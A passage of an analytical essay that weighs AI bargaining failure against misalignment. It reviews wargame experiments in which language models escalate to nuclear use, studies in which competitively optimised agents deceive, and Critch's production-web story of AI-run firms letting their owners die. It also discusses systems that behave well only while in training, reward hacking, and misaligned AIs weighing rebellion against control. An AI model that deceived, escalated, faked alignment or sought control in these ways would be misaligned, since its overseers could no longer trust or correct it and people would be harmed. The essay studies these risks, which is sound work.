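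Much of what looks like extreme hostility in these results, and much of the taste for risk, came from Payne's scoring rules and instructions. The side that acted more aggressively took territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession could only lose ground. The two sides' interests were directly opposed, as in the bottom row of the earlier table on spite, and apart from mutual annihilation, hardly any outcome was worse for both than another. The instructions also described one leader as a habitual risk-taker and told some aggressors that their opportunity might not come again.

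The rules did not force every model to escalate, though. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But GPT-5.2's restraint depended on whether the game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline. In the eight games with one, it escalated far more and won six. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it behaves in a crisis.

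Private information also played a part. In 86% of the games, the accident rule made at least one action more aggressive than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English.

### Does training to win make agents hostile?

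Clifton worried that developers who select systems for beating opponents would also select for spite. The nearest evidence concerns dishonesty. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over customers, voters and social media audiences, and the models became misaligned even when instructed to stay truthful. But the victims were the audiences, and a seller who misleads customers isn't giving anything up to hurt a competitor, as a spiteful one would.

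Agents are sometimes dishonest without such training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against each other deceived by default, before any adaptation to competition. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's bids more deceptive but didn't help it win.

The simulation by Tewolde and colleagues suggests that the effect of competition depends on the rules. When users switched to the highest-scoring models and nothing enforced cooperation, the cooperative models died out. With mediators or contracts, the same switching favoured cooperative models. The simulation selected among finished models and did not train them, so it cannot show what effect training would have.

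A proper test of spite would let agents give up some of their own points to take points from a rival, and would compare their behavior before and after competitive training. None of these experiments does this, so the claim that competition makes agents spiteful still rests on theory.

### From present agents to advanced ones

The agents in these experiments could make binding commitments only through the experimenters' software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) was still proposing commitment devices, such as accounts that hold a payment until both sides have delivered. *Empty Commitments* (2026) reports that ordinary agents even promise things they cannot do. For example, an agent without lasting memory might promise to remind someone next week.

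The 80% that models achieved with contracts therefore applies to a world in which enforcement is free and perfect. The experiment also did not test the dangerous use of commitment, in which one player unilaterally binds itself to a threat or an excessive demand, because a contract took effect only if the players accepted it.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) comes closer to the bargaining between programs that theorists have in mind. Each model submits a program that can read its opponent's code before acting, and models wrote programs that analysed the opponent and adapted. Present models can therefore write simple conditional commitments, which is mildly encouraging. But this doesn't show that rivals would choose compatible commitments when each has to commit before seeing what the other has done.

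The stakes have also been tiny. Erdogan and colleagues describe a week-long market at Anthropic in which Claude agents bargained for about seventy people and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or roughly $22 each. Most other experiments involved only points. Larger stakes might make agents more careful, but they would also give principals more reason to demand that their agents bargain hard. Most experimenters also told agents to pursue their own gain, so the results partly measure obedience to that instruction. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly warns against treating the results of its supply-chain bargains as a model's natural tendency.

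Developers also train present models on much of the same human writing, which may be why the models' average demands stay near or below half. Advanced systems that learned mostly from their own experience might not have this in common. Copies of a single model are even more alike, and most of the bargains in these experiments were between copies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together are evidence that copies can coordinate, but they don't show that rivals can agree. Even copies can end up in conflict. When Payne had Claude play against itself, one side had used nuclear weapons by turn four and the game was over by turn seven.

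Even a perfect record would be weak evidence about f, because f may depend on very rare failures, as in the earlier example of fifty disputes. Grok 4.7 reached agreement in all 30 of its bargains with full information and six messages, but an agent that failed 5% of the time would also do so about one time in five. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,000 bargains without a failure.

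It is just as easy to overestimate the risk of bargaining failure from these experiments. GPT-5.1 failed to reach a deal in 2 of its 30 four-message bargains with full information. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in fifty disputes would be 97%. But those agents stood to lose only a sale, and they could not reopen talks after their last message. Rivals facing a ruinous war would have strong reason to keep talking.

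### Results that would move the estimate

The estimate of f should fall if more capable models from rival developers clash less often than weaker ones when they can make binding commitments and have a lot to lose. It should rise if the stronger models clash just as often, or if competitive training makes models sacrifice some of their own payoff to harm each other. The experiment would have to let each side commit before seeing the other's choice, and a clash would have to leave both sides worse off than walking away.

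No existing study combines these features. The auction had rival models making simultaneous demands, but when a sale failed, the parties lost only that sale. The contracts were binding, but only on parties that had agreed to them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses threat scenarios, but to test a remedy rather than to measure how often rivals clash.

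The auction results weaken one argument for a low estimate in the early period, which is that rivals will know each other's position well. In the auction, agents that knew everyone's costs and values demanded more and traded less, and one of the strongest models was among the worst affected. An earlier illustration gave a serious early dispute a 20% chance of failure, and the case for cutting that to 5% would be stronger if it relied on the rivals talking before they commit themselves. The experiments are much weaker evidence about mature systems, because no present agent can build a joint successor with a rival.

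## Working out how much bargaining failure alignment would prevent

A system that is trying to do what its principal wants can avoid some wars by asking its principal first, an option that an indifferent system lacks. Few principals would approve of a fight that destroys the whole territory, so a system that asks and gets a considered answer should usually hold back. This is the main reason to expect b_A, the chance of a serious bargaining failure in an aligned future, to be lower than b_M, the same chance in a misaligned one. How much lower depends on how often asking would fail.

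### A fault tree for wars between aligned systems

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni address this question in *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) using a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the faults that could combine to cause it. Here the accident is an unendorsed conflict between aligned systems. They judge endorsement by the principal's considered view when the system was deployed, because a principal may later change its mind for bad reasons.

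Two things have to go wrong together:

1. A system lacks some ability it needs in order to cooperate, or it misunderstands what its principal wants in a conflict.
2. Consulting the principal does not stop the fight.

Some causes of war are missing from the tree. One is a preference for fighting that a system acquires during training. If its developer didn't want that preference, the system is misaligned, and solving alignment would remove the problem.

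Suppose A's developer is in a race and, to protect its lead, gives A a design that no outsider can inspect. Years later, A and B want a treaty over the territory. A intends to keep its word but can't prove it, and redesigning itself would take longer than the crisis allows. Clifton and his co-authors list this sort of early lock-in among their scenarios.

An early commitment can do the same damage. A's developer, worried about extortion, might build in an unbreakable rule against accepting less than half of anything, while B's developer might build in a rule that whoever paid for the survey gets 60%. Each rule looks sensible to someone who doesn't know about the other.

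A system may misunderstand its principal in two ways. It may be wrong about how bad the principal would find a particular conflict. For example, A's principal may have said in public for years that it would never make concessions, and A may take this literally and fight when B offers 40%, even though the principal was only bargaining and would have accepted. A system may also be wrong about how its principal would want it to think. The principal might have preferred A to put off all reasoning about binding commitments until advisers had studied the dangers, but A works through the problem overnight and binds itself. A is trying to help in both cases, so it still counts as aligned in Christiano's sense.

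### When asking the principal doesn't help

An aligned system should check with its principal before it does anything irreversible, and this would catch many of these mistakes. But the check can fail in several ways.

The principal's guidance may come too late. When A asks about B's offer of 40%, the principal tells it to accept, but a rule in A's design already forbids that.

An AI system may have no time to consult its principal before it acts. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems serving people with clashing aims would act far too quickly for any existing human method of settling disputes. If B's missiles can reach A's data centres in four minutes and A's principal needs an hour to meet, A will decide alone. However, clashing aims don't lead to war by themselves, and systems that can fight within minutes can probably negotiate that quickly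 too.

The principal may be out of reach. A first strike might cut A's communications or kill the government it serves. In the distant future, a system working near a star four light years away would wait at least eight years for an answer.

Or the principal's judgement may no longer be sound. Suppose B has spent a year feeding A's principal forged intelligence and flattering the principal's most aggressive advisers. When A asks whether to fight, the principal says yes. The war is still unendorsed, because the same principal would have rejected it when A went into service. A might notice the manipulation, but to act on it A would have to disobey a direct order, and developers have good reasons not to build systems that do that.

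War requires both a fault in a system and a failure of consultation, so it can be much less likely than a fault alone. Suppose, for illustration, that an aligned future contains one serious dispute, with a 20% chance that a system lacks an ability it needs and an independent 10% chance that it misreads its principal. The chance of at least one fault is then 28%. If consultation fails in a quarter of those cases, the chance of war is 7%.

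That figure is too low if haste causes both faults. Suppose half of all disputes are rushed, and in those the first condition holds 50% of the time and consultation fails 45% of the time. In the other half, the figures are 6% and 5%. The averages are still 28% and 25%, but war follows in about 11% of cases. Nearly all of these wars start in rushed disputes, where an aligned system's habit of consulting is most needed but least likely to help.

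### The production web

The best-known argument about whether alignment would be enough started with a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or system is to blame. Critch published it in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

In the story, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so automation spreads until most firms run without people and trade mainly with one another. Critch calls this network the "production web". Each company roughly maximises production in its industry. People get very cheap goods, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and because prices are low, nobody can show a court that consumers were harmed. By the time people are certain the companies don't serve human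 interests, they depend on them too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one the software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up. They all end the same way, because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and a person who wanders off will rejoin the others. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, he thinks aligning or shutting down one company's system may not change where the economy is going. He recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure.

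Christiano objected in the comments that he could not see where an aligned company would go wrong. It would automate too, trade just as fast, and then give its shareholders what it had earned. If shareholders are running out of food and air while the factories keep running, their systems know of an option that would be far better for the shareholders and don't care. Christiano concluded that such systems are very misaligned, and that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that they are misaligned.

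Critch answered by describing how a company might get there. At first the system that acts as chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, even after it warns that it will drift from the board's wishes. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but none of them manages to arrange it, which Critch called a failure to bargain. He also treated alignment as a matter of degree, in which tiny faults compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

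Christiano was not persuaded. To him, a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent is a system that does good things only while someone can check, and that knows its other actions will lead to its owner's death. But he agreed that an aligned system won't necessarily bargain successfully.

They also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure would be. Christiano thought that an aligned company would lose very little by looking after people. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half of their share of the economy by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Critch replied that companies trying to keep up will often copy or invest in the ruthless ones, and that the ruthless parts of rival companies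 may cooperate better than the rivals themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete example of such cooperation and did not think he had received one.

Under the definition of alignment used here, Christiano has the stronger argument about the systems. Systems that let their owners die when they could easily have saved them are not trying to do what their owners want. But Critch's story may still explain why boards would use such systems. Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Christiano, said that competition is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. If so, a failure to bargain among humans would be a cause of m in the model.

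### How the label changes the ranking

Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that this kind of race, between two or more cultures, would lead to involuntary human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI system. As an illustration, the table shows how much of the future's value each solution would save if we treat these figures as exact and the race as a production web, and assume that there are no other risks and that the future is worth 0 after either disaster.

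| Reading of the production web | Saved by solving misalignment | Saved by solving bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment (Christiano) | 13% | 0% |
| Bargaining failure between aligned systems | about 3% | 10% |
| Misalignment that a deal would have kept in check | 13% | 10% |

The events are the same in every row, but which problem is larger changes from row to row. Anyone comparing two people's estimates therefore has to check which problem each person counted stories like this one under. If the misalignment estimate comes from someone who reads the story as Christiano does, and the bargaining failure estimate comes from someone who reads it the other way, both estimates include the production web.

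Asking what would have prevented the disaster is more useful than arguing about what to call it. The last row is probably closest to what Critch described, because he accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies' systems and thought a deal between the boards would have saved everyone. If so, the 10% is part of the loss that occurs only when both problems are present, and it doesn't affect which problem is larger.

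The boards are also made up of humans, so someone who counts only bargaining between AI systems would attribute the deal to human diplomacy and leave 0% in the last column of every row.

Another commenter in the same discussion described a war that fits the fault tree better. Two governments hand most military decisions to AI systems that are mostly aligned but less competent at making them than everyone believes. The systems make hair-trigger commitments and explain them to their governments, which agree that this is the best strategy. Then something triggers the commitments. People don't intervene, either because the fighting moves too fast or because they believe their best chance is to leave the systems in charge, and it continues until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed for good. Consulting the governments didn't prevent this because they were as mistaken about the strategy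 as the systems were.

Shulman found it implausible that governments would irreversibly hand over so much to systems so incompetent. He argued that a system powerful enough to run a war should be able to forecast one, and that an honest system would share the forecast. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system do well in many other fields and wrongly assume it was good at this too. Shulman's argument is a strong reason to expect fewer such wars if systems are aligned, but it requires them to be good at predicting their own bargaining failures. A system can be excellent at engineering but have little experience of crises between AI systems, because hardly any have happened.

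### Torges on leaving the problem to the systems

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who also took part, thought that solving alignment might be enough to solve cooperation. If each system reliably serves its principal, people could ask the systems to design more cooperative successors. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to change if it thought its rivals might do the same.

Torges argues that developers cannot safely count on this. By the time the systems are capable enough, training may already have fixed which deals each one finds acceptable and which threats it believes. One system might expect others to take its threat seriously while its opponent is sure the threat is a bluff. Such differences can come from something as trivial as the random numbers a neural network starts training with, or the opponents each system happened to practise against.

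Humans raised in different societies can develop different standards. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Torges cites research by Henrich and colleagues in which Western students' average offers usually fell between 42% and 48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less across cultures than within one, but Torges regards this as weak evidence of different standards because people may just distrust strangers.

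Torges's deeper argument is that agreeing on a standard is itself a bargain. Suppose A and B realise that their ideas of fairness clash and look for a common rule. One rule would give A 60% of the territory and another would give B 60%. If both systems can work out who gains from each rule, choosing a rule is the same dispute as before. They could look for a rule for choosing rules, but the same dispute would arise over that rule, and over any rule for choosing it.

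Developers may find it easier to agree because they know less. If they choose a rule before anyone can tell which side it will favour, each expects 50% from either rule and nothing from a clash, so they have little reason to insist on one. Torges adds that people tend to fear a catastrophe more than they value a slightly larger share of something enormous, and he expects this bias to be weaker in AI systems. After agreeing, the developers could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build a single system together.

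This part of the argument depends on how little developers know about which rules would favor them. A company that expects to have the strongest system already knows that it would gain from a rule that rewards strength. In Torges's simple model, agreement is close to certain only if one developer is clearly ahead and the others adapt to its choice. In that case, the leader's system might dominate anyway and have nobody to bargain with. In a close race, developers may settle their systems' standards before seeing what their rivals have done.

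Although each agreement needs another one first, the two systems won't necessarily keep disagreeing. They might both find an even split obvious at the first step. Torges accepts that advanced systems may reason their way to a solution both can accept, and says only that training isn't guaranteed to produce systems that reason this way. So he has shown that some risk of bargaining failure could remain even if the systems are aligned and intelligent, but not how large that risk is.

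### Reducing conflict when alignment fails

Even if alignment fails, it may still be possible to affect how misaligned systems treat one another. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think that broad changes to a system's preferences are more likely to work than detailed ones, such as making it careful about commitments. Their main example of a broad change is making a system less spiteful. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as an intrinsic desire, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want.

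The argument starts from a thought experiment about a SmartVault, a building that an AI system runs to protect a diamond. Part of the system, the reporter, answers people's questions about whether the diamond is safe. Its overseers reward answers they approve of, but they can't easily tell whether the reporter has learned the goal of telling the truth or of saying what they like to hear.

Now suppose that the overseers train two SmartVaults in a shared environment and repeatedly keep whichever gets more reward. Without interference, each would score 10. SmartVault 1 finds a way to interfere that lowers its own score by 1 point and SmartVault 2's by 3. It wins 9 to 7, and the overseers keep it. They would do so whether or not its reporter was honest, because only the relative scores matter. After many rounds, the surviving systems may want to harm rivals for its own sake. If the overseers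 instead kept every system that scored at least 9.5, interfering would get SmartVault 1 removed.

The overseers can therefore predict that the first method encourages spite even if they can't predict which goal the system will learn. Clifton and his co-authors compare this with human evolution. An observer could hardly have guessed exactly what people would care about, but might have predicted from the way early humans competed that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

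A system might learn to dislike only the particular rival it trained with, which would matter much less than a general dislike of rivals. The general dislike is more likely if the system trains in several competitive environments, because "find out what the other side wants and prevent it" is simpler to learn than a separate dislike of each rival.

Spite could also arise without any such contest. Two systems might learn in training to cooperate by threatening each other with endless punishment for cheating. If the threat works, neither cheats during training, so neither suffers the consequences of a punishment that is far too harsh. The developers would discover the harsh punishment only after release, when someone cheats or seems to. Systems could also copy vengeful behaviour from the people whose examples they learn from.

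### The objection that misaligned systems are hard to steer

If developers could control what a system wants, they would presumably have aligned it, so it is odd to plan on removing spite from a system they have failed to align. Training may also stop affecting a system's goals once the system understands that it is in training and that good behaviour will get it released, because it can then behave well whatever it wants. Clifton and his co-authors call this "playing the training game", and the SmartVault argument applies only to systems that have not yet started doing it.

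Macé and colleagues examine two accounts of how an AI system's goals might form. In the first, the system begins with loose habits and impulses that later harden into a stable goal. Developers then have to predict which impulses training will produce and how these will shape the final goal. In the second, the order of events hardly matters, and the final goal depends on what training rewards and which kinds of goals neural networks learn most easily. Removing contests from training might still help, but only if networks don't naturally tend towards deception and the goal they learn carries over to new situations.

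They say they are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned system. They kept working on it because nothing known about alignment seemed to rule it out, and because some of the changes, such as judging systems by their own scores, might require few resources and be easy for developers to accept. These are reasons to try, but they aren't evidence that it will work.

A developer who succeeded could still do some harm, because rivals may offer worse terms to a system they know is less vengeful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know what the developer changed or may already have committed themselves. The harm also matters less if the system is misaligned, because a bad deal for that system may be no loss to humans. A second difficulty is that systems sometimes need to punish others to deter them, and nobody yet has a good test for distinguishing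 this from spite.

Other proposals target different preferences. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively suggests that if training will produce a system that seeks reward in unintended ways, developers should steer it towards a harmless version of that motive. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying some of the preferences that are easy to satisfy, so that systems have less reason to become adversaries.

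Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends making AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that a misaligned system would prefer a safe payment to a gamble on taking control. Suppose that cooperation pays 1 unit for certain and a successful rebellion would win a million. A risk-neutral system would rebel if its chance of success were above one in a million. Now suppose the system values x units at 1 − e^(−5x), so that the first unit gives it more than 99% of the maximum possible value. It would then rebel only if its chance of success were above 99%. If it doubted that humans would pay, it would rebel at a lower chance of success. Forethought concedes that the method fails for systems powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning.

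All of these proposals do little about the problem of incompatible demands, because even systems that are risk-averse and not spiteful can make incompatible demands of each other.

### What the answers do to b_A and b_M

In aligned futures, b_A depends directly on how often consultation fails. In the earlier illustration, war followed a serious dispute 7% of the time when the two faults were independent. If half of all aligned futures have several comparable powers and each of those futures contains one such dispute, b_A is 3.5%. It rises to about 5.7% if haste causes both faults, and to 14% if consultation never helps. It falls to zero if consultation always works. Someone who thinks alignment solves nearly all bargaining problems therefore has to believe either that systems will almost never be too rushed, isolated or tightly bound to consult their principals, or that they will rarely fall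 short in ability or in understanding their principals.

Torges's argument is a reason not to set b_A at zero just because the systems will be clever. An agreement between developers on a shared way of bargaining would lower b_A. It might also lower b_M, if a system kept that way of bargaining even when its other goals had gone wrong.

How we classify the production web makes a larger difference than any of this. With Critch's figures, it adds about 10 percentage points to b_A if we count it as a bargaining failure between aligned systems, or to m if we count it as misalignment.

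Work on reducing spite mostly affects b_M, since an aligned system will be spiteful only if its principal is or if it has misunderstood its principal. Suppose that half of misaligned futures have several comparable powers, that those powers fail to agree 30% of the time, and that spite causes a third of these failures. If better training prevented half of the failures caused by spite, b_M would fall from 15% to 12.5%.

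The benefit to humans would usually be smaller than that suggests. Macé and colleagues point out that conflict destroys much of value mainly when at least one of the systems is reasonably well aligned. The exception is a system that causes suffering because it values suffering. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* offers a guess that influencing futures without human control matters less than keeping control, but says this guess has historically been very unstable. Because the test of which problem is larger doesn't use b_M, even complete success against spite could only change where the next grant should go.

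## Weighing the losses under different moral views

A 3.5% chance that aligned systems fail to agree could be a minor worry or the worst thing about the future, depending on what the systems do to each other and to everyone else when they fail. The size test therefore requires estimates of d_A, the value that such a failure destroys, and u, the value of a peaceful misaligned future. Both depend on moral judgements as well as predictions.

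### Waste, destruction and deliberate harm

The mildest loss is waste. When A and B each asked for 40% of the territory, a fifth of it went unused, so d_A was 0.2. An arms race that ends in a treaty is similarly wasteful, because the factories that built the weapons could have built something else.

A war can also kill everyone on both sides. The loss can't exceed the whole value of the peaceful future they would otherwise have had, so d_A is at most 1. It may be less, because another civilisation may eventually replace humanity. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a better than even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Failing that, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. The chance that nobody replaces humanity is then about 25%, and if the replacements were as good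 as humans on average, extinction would lose only a quarter of the future's value. But a war between AI systems might well leave the Earth uninhabitable. Only aliens could then replace humanity, and the loss would be about half.

One participant in an EA Forum *Discussion Thread* held that the risk of all intelligence from Earth going extinct comes mostly from future wars, while AI mostly affects how good the future is if intelligence survives. People would want some of those wars, so not all of that risk counts as bargaining failure.

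Deliberate harm is different because it has no natural limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, has an example in which Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If she has committed to carrying out the threat and Bob has committed to refusing, the animals suffer and neither Alice nor Bob gains anything. Alice can breed as many animals as her resources can support, so the harm can exceed all the good that Bob does with his resources. In the model, d_A is then greater than 1.

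Alice could instead threaten to destroy something that Bob values. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less worrying, because she can usually put more pressure on him by causing harm elsewhere, without giving up any more herself, and she doesn't need to get past his defences to do it. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi suggest that a group holding a star system could keep out a much richer attacker, because the distances are vast and the group could create protective dust clouds. That would make wars of destruction rarer, but it wouldn't stop Alice from mistreating animals in her own star system.

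If Bob gives in, he loses resources but bargaining hasn't failed, just as it didn't fail when B accepted 40% of the territory. Moorhouse and MacAskill count such losses as a danger too. People with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of what they own without anyone carrying out a threat. Those losses don't belong in d_A, though, because they don't come from bargaining failure.

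### How a small share of resources can cancel a whole future

Suppose a civilisation spends 99% of its resources well and 1% on carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit of good use does good, the total is

0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The future is then slightly worse than no future at all. Had the same 1% simply gone to waste, the total would have been 0.99. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this case in a footnote, along with the milder one in which harms and goods weigh equally. The same sum gives the results for other weights:

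| Harm per unit, relative to good per unit | Value left if 1% goes to threats | Share of resources that would cancel everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% |

Someone may put a high weight on suffering because they think it matters more than an equal amount of happiness. A second reason is that extreme suffering may be easier to produce than extreme happiness, as it certainly is in humans. MacAskill and Assadi explain the human case by evolution. An animal can lose all its chances of having offspring in a few seconds, by being eaten, but nothing that happens in a few seconds can improve those chances as much. Evolution therefore made the worst pains more intense than the greatest joys. Minds that didn't evolve this way might be capable of joys as great as their worst pains, which would remove the second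 reason for a high weight.

MacAskill estimates, in unpublished work that allows for moral uncertainty, that bads deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. At those weights, the loss from the threats in the table is between 5% and 11%.

However, the table assumes that the other 99% of resources go to the best possible use. MacAskill expects much less, putting the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5–10% of what it could be. Few people look for the use of their money that does the most good, whereas a threatener has every reason to look for the harm its target hates most. So suppose ordinary uses do a tenth as much good as the best ones, in line with MacAskill's upper figure, while threats do the worst harm available. If harms and goods have equal weight, the civilisation gets 0.099 from ordinary uses and loses 0.01 to the threats. It would have had 0.1 in peacetime,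 so it loses 11% instead of 2%. If harms have ten times the weight, the total is 0.099 − 0.1, and the future is again slightly worse than nothing.

None of this makes a future with executed threats likely. With a weight of 100 in the original case, a 1% chance of such a future is about as bad in expectation as a 1% chance of losing the future altogether. Executed threats dominate the comparison only if they are fairly likely, take up a larger share of resources, or do far more harm per unit of resources than a weight of 100 implies.

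### Moorhouse and MacAskill's cases

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is a narrow target that most people won't aim at. But even a small minority that does aim at it might get most of what it wants by trading with everyone else. For example, one group could turn the Milky Way into a pleasant home for people much like us and leave the other galaxies to a group that wants as much happiness as possible. They add that threats could prevent this, because bargaining between groups with different values also makes threats possible.

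How much executed threats would reduce the value of a future depends on what makes a future valuable. Some theories put a ceiling on value, so that a second wonderful galaxy adds less than the first, and a billionth adds almost nothing. Joint versions of these theories subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the ceiling to the result, while separate versions apply the ceiling to the goods alone and then subtract the bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a future in which executed threats took up a small but meaningful share of resources would be "mostly great", meaning at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

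| Ceiling on value? | Goods and bads | Do bads weigh heavily? | Mostly great? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Joint | No | Likely |
| Yes | Joint | Yes | Unlikely |
| Yes | Separate | Either | Unlikely; probably zero or worse |
| No | – | No | Uncertain |
| No | – | Yes | Unlikely |

Separate theories are extremely sensitive to harm. Suppose one happy solar system is worth 0.5, where the maximum is 1, and one solar system of misery is equally bad. A civilisation could reach about 10²² stars. If it fills all of them with happy people except one, where somebody carries out a threat, the goods come to almost 1 and the bads to 0.5, so the total is only about half the maximum. If 1% of the stars go to threats, the bads also reach their limit and the total is zero. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the total is far below zero.

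Joint theories can make executed threats look much less serious than other theories do, but they have a strange feature that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. If 1% of resources go to threats and bads get a weight of 98, the goods exceed the bads by 1% of the available stars. That is still 10²⁰ happy solar systems, so the future is close to the maximum. At a weight of 100, the bads exceed the goods by the same amount, and the future is terrible. It is hard to believe that such a small change in the weight could matter so much, and this is a serious problem for joint theories.

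The fourth row of the table is poor evidence that bargaining failure is a large problem. When bads don't weigh heavily and value has no ceiling, a future that spends 1% of its resources on threats loses only about 2% of the value of the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure about this case mainly because it involves theories on which nearly all resources should go to one very particular use, and groups with such demands have little to offer one another in trade. They think a mostly great future would be unlikely by the standards of most of these theories, even without threats.

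They conclude that people should try hard to prevent executed threats, even at some cost. They also admit they "have not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They say little has been written publicly, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They doubt that laws would reliably solve the problem. Existing laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence, but Bob can still legally tell Alice that he'll be miserable unless she gives him money. It may be very hard to draw a line that rules out all destructive threats and that every group would accept.

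The argument assumes that threats use up a meaningful share of resources and works out what follows, so it gives us good reason to think that d_A could be very large, but no reason to raise b_A.

### The suffering-focused case for putting conflict first

The last two rows of the weights table are the realistic ones for some people. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* uses "downside-focused" for moral views that, in practice, mostly recommend making bad things less likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several of them. On some, an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it produces much more good, while on others no amount of good can make up for the worst suffering. A third group includes what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than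 happiness, but at best neutral to create someone with a happy life.

The guide gives a three-step argument for working on s-risks. First, we should try to influence the long-term future, because most of the beings we could affect will live then. Second, reducing intense suffering should be among our highest priorities. Third, the best way to do this is to prevent the worst outcomes, since a few of them may contain far more suffering than a typical future.

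Putting conflict first also requires believing that it would cause a large share of those worst outcomes. The guide gives other possible causes. A civilisation might run enormous computations on minds that can suffer, simulate evolution in detail, or spread wild animals to other planets without considering how they would live. A cruel person might gain control of powerful technology. Someone who expects most future suffering to come from indifference could accept every moral premise in the guide and still not prioritise conflict between AI systems.

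Strict versions of these views also change how we measure the loss from misalignment. If only suffering counts, a universe full of paperclips with no sentient beings is a perfect outcome, and a mostly happy human civilisation with some misery is worse. Misalignment of this kind would then cause no loss, and any suffering from conflict between aligned systems would make bargaining failure the larger problem. However, misaligned systems might create minds that suffer. According to the guide, solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI, but this doesn't mean that alignment has no effect on them.

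An obvious reply is that the worst outcomes are improbable. According to the guide itself, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks as a whole are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. Both claims could be true, since the worst s-risks are only some of them. But anyone who combines the probability of s-risks as a whole with the severity of the worst ones will overestimate the expected loss.

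MacAskill also replies that, even when he counts each bad several times, he expects people to miss opportunities for good far more often than they create bads. He therefore suspects that making good futures better deserves more priority than reducing s-risks, though he is "far from certain".

Another argument rests on option value, the benefit of being able to choose later. Nobody knows which moral view is right, so perhaps we should make sure that humans survive long enough to find out. The guide answers that in futures with s-risks, human values also tend to have lost control. If civilisations spread among the stars before people have thought carefully about morality, the distances could make it very hard to coordinate on anything they discover later. This answer is persuasive against the idea that survival alone is enough, but it gives no special priority to bargaining, because a misaligned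 system that took control would also end humanity's chance to choose.

The guide uses uncertainty in the opposite way. Most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good, so preventing suffering is a relatively safe choice for someone who is unsure. How much weight this deserves depends on how we compare moral theories that use different scales. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three equally likely theories:

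| Outcome | No limits on value | Limits in both directions | Ceiling but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If we average these numbers, the worst future scores about −3,334, so a 1 in 3,335 chance of it would cancel a 3,334 in 3,335 chance of the best future. But we got these numbers by assuming that all three theories agree about how much better the best future is than extinction. We could just as well assume that they agree about how much worse the worst future is than extinction. The last column would then run from −1 to 0.0001, and a 40% chance of the worst future would cancel a 60% chance of the best.

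MacAskill and Moorhouse find both methods implausible, because each theory's weight would change whenever astronomers discovered that humanity could reach more or fewer stars. Other methods give different answers. Moral uncertainty is a good reason to take executed threats seriously, but it doesn't establish how much weight they should get.

### What a misaligned future is worth

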